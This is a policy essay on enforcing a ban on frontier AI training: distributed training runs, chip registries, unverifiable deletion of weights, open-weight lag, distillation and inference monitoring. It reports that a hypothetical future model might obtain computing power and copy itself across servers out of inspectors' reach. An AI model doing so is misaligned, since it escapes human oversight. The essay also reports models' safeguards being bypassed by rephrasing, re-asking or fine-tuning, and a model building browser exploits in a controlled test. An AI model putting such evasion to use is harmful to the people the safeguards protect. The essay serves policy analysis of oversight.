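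Spreading a training run across these sites would not hide it from inspectors. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, about 30 times the estimated minimum for detection, and could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP by itself in 100 days. A treaty would only need to require that computation at linked sites be added together, much as the American rule on renting chips abroad already counts linked data centers as one.

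The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a similar case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations, and governments could track their chip purchases. They add that connecting many smaller sites would require big cable-laying projects that are easy to spot. This last point is the least secure, though the point about chip purchases doesn't depend on it. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States already has a great deal of unused fiber, and low-communication training needs far less capacity.

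### Small sites working over the internet

Training runs over the internet are much harder to see from above, but so far they have been small. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect organized the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. At its peak, the run used 112 H100s at 14 sites. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent several minutes exchanging updates. The whole run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 was roughly as capable as a model with 1.5 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained with similar compute.

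*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run about eight times as large as INTELLECT-1. Around 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different participants joined at some point during the run, and a blockchain system rewarded them for useful work. Compressing each update more than 146-fold kept the exchanges to 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training. The chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1.

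Covenant-72B is a respectable model by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in 2023 on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better on several other tests. Jack Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B impressive but far from the frontier, since it used perhaps 160 chips and frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

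Two later projects are more notable for their methods than their size. Steffen Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run that split a model of 100 billion weights among many participants, so that none needed the memory for a whole copy. The run reached about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center, but the organizers stopped it after two days to save money. Avraham and colleagues also split up their model, Pluralis-8B, and trained it for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a cluster of H100s.

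The table compares these runs with two that used ordinary clusters. The compute figures for the internet runs come from the rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, internet, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, internet, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B, internet, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
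| Pluralis-8B, internet, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one cluster, 2024 | 37 billion in use | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one cluster, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

No larger internet run seems to have appeared since Covenant-72B. The blockchain network that hosted it later produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B used less than half the compute at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. The treaty would still have required approval for a run of that size. It would also have required monitoring of any site with eight B200s, which are equivalent to about 18 H100s, slightly more than the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

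### Could internet runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Compute for these internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier runs was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

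Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will prevent large training runs across many sites. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, long intervals between exchanges and light compression. Heavier compression would in theory allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. That model would also need eight times as much text, so the run would use 64 times as much compute. Sending updates while training continues, rather than pausing to send them, could allow another four times as much. Together, these changes would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still well short of the frontier. Many of the techniques are untested at scale or in combination, and Epoch AI expects some to fail. Covenant-72B, a later model seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, lost less training time to communication, which gives Epoch AI's view some support.

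Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is getting enough hardware, and uses two older networks to judge how much an internet project might attract. One of them, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A training network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of computing, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much hardware volunteers might contribute.

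Bitcoin's rewards have led people to build about $30 billion worth of specialized machines and the buildings that house them. Those machines are no use for training AI, but the same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The blockchain rewards in Covenant-72B are an attempt to attract investment in a similar way. However, Bitcoin miners can sell their rewards immediately, and it is unclear who would pay contributors on that scale to train a model.

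The two comparisons suggest that training runs over the internet could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that nobody is likely to gather enough compute for it this decade. The companies with the most chips have little reason to try, because they can afford data centers that train models more efficiently.

Events since then support the doubts about hardware. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of around 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, and no published run comes close. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is growth of roughly 5-fold a year, no faster than at the frontier. If the largest frontier runs have reached 10^27 FLOP, they now use about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though,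 and one rich backer could change the pace.

But "not this decade" assumes that the frontier keeps moving, and a ban would stop it. Training runs over the internet would then need to grow 2,000-fold to reach a fixed target of 10^27 FLOP, which would take two and a half years at 20-fold growth a year and nearly five at 5-fold. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, these times would shrink to about two and three years. A treaty would outlaw such runs long before they reached that size, so the outcome would depend on whether governments could find and stop them.

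### What distribution changes for inspectors

Distributed training does not reduce the number of chips a violator needs. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s in one building. If spreading the work across sites raised the compute needed by half, as Epoch AI's figure for eight sites suggests, the run would take 435,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of the world's AI computing power. Kryś and colleagues conclude for this reason that export controls on chips will remain relevant. The violator would still have to buy the chips, and a registry of every sale would show that a very large number were missing.

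Satellites would lose much more of their usefulness. They are most useful under a high limit, such as 10^27 FLOP, but largely lose that usefulness if the same run can be split across many small sites. A limit of 10^24 FLOP loses little by comparison, because satellites could not enforce it anyway. Under that limit, distributed training mainly threatens the rule that lets people keep small clusters unmonitored.

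In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates distributed training runs and finds that they could exceed the compute thresholds in current laws and proposed treaties, at extra cost. Rahman recommends a chip registry, whistleblower programs, short-notice inspections, and limits on the memory as well as the speed of unmonitored clusters.

A registry of AI chips would miss consumer graphics cards like those used to train Pluralis-8B, as well as the million or so H100-equivalents that may stay unaccounted for. At the speed of that run, reaching the 10^24 FLOP limit would take more than four years. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could pass the limit in about five days, but it would need more than ten years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

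Such a network would hardly be secret, because it has to advertise for contributors, and the projects so far have published their progress. But it would be difficult to stop. Kryś and colleagues worry about a network in which the participants coordinate directly, leaving no company to prosecute and no central machine to switch off. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote in 2025, and the newer ones still have central parts. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to choose which contributions to accept, and a single gatekeeper admitted every machine to Pluralis-8B. Governments could act against the people who run these services. A state that wanted to train a model in secret could not recruit the public, so it would need its own chips.

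Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than the first stage of training. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the best. Separate machines can produce the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they rarely need to communicate. Prime Intellect did this over the internet for INTELLECT-2, using about four times as much compute to produce the attempts as to update the weights. It trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on centralized hardware, which suggests that centralized training is still more convenient, even for a company that specializes in distributed training. But Transformer points out that if developers came to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, they would have less need for large facilities or new cables, which would weaken the argument that monitoring is easy.

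Governments might try to slow the development of these methods. The regime Barnett considers would restrict research that advances distributed training, as well as research that makes AI more capable. Google's work shows that such a restriction would be awkward, because a method that keeps a data center running when chips fail also makes it easier to train across separate sites. The basic techniques, which also weaken the cable limits that Scher and Thiergart proposed, are already public and would remain so under a ban on further improvements.

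## What hardware control can do once a model has been trained

Chip registries, satellite searches and meters are meant to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes. If they fail, or if a developer trained a dangerous model before the ban began, the hardware is much less useful to inspectors. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

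### Why one copy needs so few chips

Training is expensive mainly because the model has to process trillions of tokens. Answering a question takes perhaps a few thousand. Each token also costs only about a third as much, because the weights do not change:

inference compute ≈ 2 × weights in use × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so generating a million tokens, enough text for seven or eight novels, takes about 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP. Training the model took 45 million times as much computation. Chips tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training. At 10^14 useful operations a second, a quarter of the speed assumed for training, one H100 would take about 12 minutes to generate the million tokens.

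Memory usually determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model, because the chips have to hold all of the model's weights, including those not used for a given token. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model. The draft treaty would allow up to 16 without monitoring.

Some newer models are too big for 16 H100s. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 TB, and 16 H100s hold just under 1.3 TB. But the treaty counts chips by speed, and Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory while being no faster than the H100. Sixteen H200s would be within the limit and could hold more than 2.2 TB. The memory cap that Rahman recommends to hinder distributed training would therefore also make it harder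 to run the largest models unnoticed. A user willing to wait longer for answers could still keep part of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory.

Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Such comparisons rely on benchmarks, and small models often do worse at recalling facts. Even so, a capability that at first needs a rack of servers may run on a gaming computer a year later.

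### Why no state can prove that it has deleted a model

A government that discovered a dangerous model could order its developer to delete it, and foreign inspectors could watch technicians wipe the drives. Barnett argues that other governments still could not be sure that every copy was gone, and calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

Ordinary training already produces many copies of a model, because developers run it on many chips at once and repeatedly save its weights. Inspectors would have to trace all of these copies. Even secure hardware with tamper-proof logs might not account for every copy, because measurements of physical properties such as a chip's power use could reveal the weights. This would be much easier for a developer who wanted to cheat than for an outside thief.

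Material accounting can't detect whether someone has copied a trained model. It works for plutonium because anyone who removes some leaves less behind, but copying a file removes nothing, so the owner's records would look the same either way.

Cryptography can solve a related but easier problem. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that a developer has removed the influence of certain data from a model and that all later answers come from the altered version. The proof covers which model the developer uses, and the paper explicitly excludes physical deletion of the old weights. A government could use such a proof to show what its declared data centers were running, but not to show that it had kept no copy of the old weights elsewhere.

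It would be easier to stop the weights from spreading in the first place. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to confine a model's weights to a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to stop even the developer's own staff from taking them. Inspectors would need to be there before training began. Barnett warns that if surveillance starts only after a dangerous model exists, somebody may already have taken the weights.

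A hidden copy of a model's weights would also remove most of the warning that a treaty is supposed to provide. A state that had one could load it onto its existing chips the same day it broke the agreement, rather than first having to complete a training run, which might take weeks or months.

### How quickly open models catch up

While a model stays inside one company, a government at least knows whom to question. Once the developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may download them. The delay between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and in an open one therefore matters.

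Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag for December 3, 2026, using an index for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so open models are probably further behind the models companies have internally.

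Most other estimates are slightly higher. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests than developers of closed models do, an estimate of three months may be too low.

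Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were 6 to 7 months behind, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute, which tested earlier models, put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

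Defenders can make good use of a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected organizations. These organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was also strong at building such attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government center had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

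A hardware ban could stop Z.ai from training a successor to GLM-5.3, but it could not recall GLM-5.3. The value of a ban therefore depends heavily on when it starts. If it starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, a violator needs a large cluster to make one. If a single company has already trained one and kept it closed, the ban can still stop other developers from catching up, which might otherwise take them three to ten months at the recent pace. Once the weights are public, the ban can only limit how people use the model and what they build next.

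Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. It is hard to know when that will be, and Barnett warns that governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. Governments could gain some time by restricting the release of weights, which doesn't require control of hardware. But open models have many legitimate uses, such as letting a hospital keep its data on its own machines, and Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

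### How released models make new ones cheaper

A released model also gives other developers a cheap starting point. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data to teach it a skill or change its behavior. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, but testers at AISI seldom needed it, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they could get it to comply by asking again.

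Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can transfer a lot of ability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), developers trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 percent.

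According to Epoch AI, around 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could do it in about 33 hours. The treaty would require approval for a new model only above 10^22 FLOP, 13 times as much. The run needs so little computation because other companies have already trained both DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller model.

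Distillation mainly helps developers make smaller, cheaper versions of existing models, and is less useful for advancing the frontier. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer get close to a frontier model's general abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be much bigger for a narrow skill. A developer who wants strong reasoning across many fields will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning.

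This is a problem for a ban if the original model is dangerous or nearly so. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so. Developers of closed models can also limit distillation by blocking customers who collect answers in bulk, or by not releasing their best models. Neither defense works once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model privately and record as many answers as they like.

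### Limiting how many copies run

Hardware still limits how much anyone can do with a trained model. One set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once, so it helps to count working copies, each handling one conversation or task. If each copy of DeepSeek-V3 writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, an H100 performing 10^14 useful operations a second can supply the computation for about 27 copies.

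| Hardware | H100s or equivalent | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster under the draft treaty | 16 | 430 |
| Site at the detection floor | 10,000 | 270,000 |
| Chips that may stay unaccounted for worldwide | 1 million | 27 million |
| Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center | 1.475 million | 40 million |

The same hardware would run a tenth as many copies of a model that used ten times as many weights for each token. Either way, anyone who wanted to replace the workforce of a large industry, or read all of a country's private messages, would need a site that inspectors could find. The United States and China have authority over most such sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

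Even 430 copies, the smallest number in the table, could do as much as a sizable company of programmers by working day and night. The unaccounted-for chips could run tens of millions of copies, though they probably belong to many different owners. A cap measured in H100-equivalents also weakens as hardware improves. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new chips can improve much more at running models than their raw speed suggests, so the same cap would gradually allow more copies.

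Large clusters also matter if a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons at great length. Developers have found that a model often does better when it can reason longer or make more attempts before answering. If a problem took DeepSeek-V3 ten trillion tokens to solve, sixteen H100s would need almost 15 years, while Colossus 2 could finish in about an hour and a half, provided the work could be split among all its chips. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results require this much computing, they may be possible only on clusters that inspectors already monitor.

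Current cyberattacks need far less computing power. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 steps, but a cap on hardware would not have caused this.

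### Harms that need only one copy

Limiting the scale at which a trained model runs does very little when an attacker needs only one success. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated browser reaches those users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to find the flaws and built attacks on six releases of the browser. Opening a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

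Each attack took about $1,000 worth of computing. That buys 500 chip-hours at the $2 hourly rent DeepSeek assumed for its chips, or about 31 hours on 16 chips. Even a limit as strict as a single H100 would only have slowed the work down, to about three weeks.

The best defense here is for Mozilla to deliver its fixes faster, and the same models can help defenders find flaws. Scher and colleagues doubt that defense will always be enough, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favor the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the tools before the repairs exist. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, limiting the model to 430 copies would provide almost no protection.

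Barnett also considers future models that could obtain computing power on their own and copy themselves to new servers. A dangerous model with these abilities might spread across machines belonging to thousands of owners who had not chosen to run it. Inspections of declared data centers would not reach these copies. He cites a RAND report that examines shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and adds that even these measures might fail.

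### What monitoring of inference would require

If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. According to Scher and Thiergart, verifying control over its use requires that inspectors know of every running copy and that every copy has the required oversight.

In one form of oversight that Barnett describes, inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or improving AI systems. Providers of closed models already use automatic filters to look for misuse, and can ban customers. Under a treaty, rival governments would need to be confident that each other's filters were running. Scher and Thiergart expect that verifying this would be difficult and might require new chips. The filters would also have to process people's private requests, and someone running a downloaded model at home could leave the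 filters out.

The alternative is to check that chips run only approved models, without looking at what users ask. Inspectors could check a hash of the model's weights against a list of approved ones, or re-run a sample of the work as they would for training. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so every company that fine-tuned a model for its own customers would need a new approval. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure records of how a model was changed could show that it is only a slightly altered version of an approved one. This would help honest companies, but a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's safeguards.

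A more speculative idea is to keep one small part of the model in a monitored data center. Users could run the rest anywhere, but every answer would have to pass through the monitored part, so inspectors would know about all use. Scher and Thiergart list many difficulties, including the need to make the monitored part very hard to reproduce. The approach could work only if the model's full weights had never leaked.

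Finding every copy is the harder of the two conditions. Inspectors would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model. About a million H100-equivalents may remain unaccounted for, which could form 62,500 clusters of 16, each small enough to fit in an ordinary office. If a distilled version ran on a consumer graphics card, inspectors would also have to search private homes. Barnett concludes that containing such a model might be prohibitively difficult, and that not training it would cost far less.

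### Destroying the stock when the recipe remains

Chemical disarmament shows that a ban can achieve a great deal without erasing knowledge. Countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors could verify this because incinerated nerve agent no longer exists, and nobody can recreate it from a file. Chemists still know how to make sarin, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released its own on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. To make it, however, the cult had to buy the ingredients and build a plant.

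Controls on chips limit what someone can do with an AI training method, much as controls on precursors limit what someone can do with a recipe for sarin. A trained model's weights are more like a stockpile of sarin because they are ready to use. But their owner can copy them at almost no cost and hide the copies on a drive in a drawer, so inspectors can't verify that all of them are gone.

Governments could verify the destruction of chips. Crushing an H100 is as irreversible as burning sarin, and the chip's serial number can come off the registry. If a dangerous model escaped, governments could still reduce the number of machines able to run it. They would start with the large sites and find the smallest clusters last. This would be enormously disruptive, because the same chips run the models that hospitals, banks and offices use every day.
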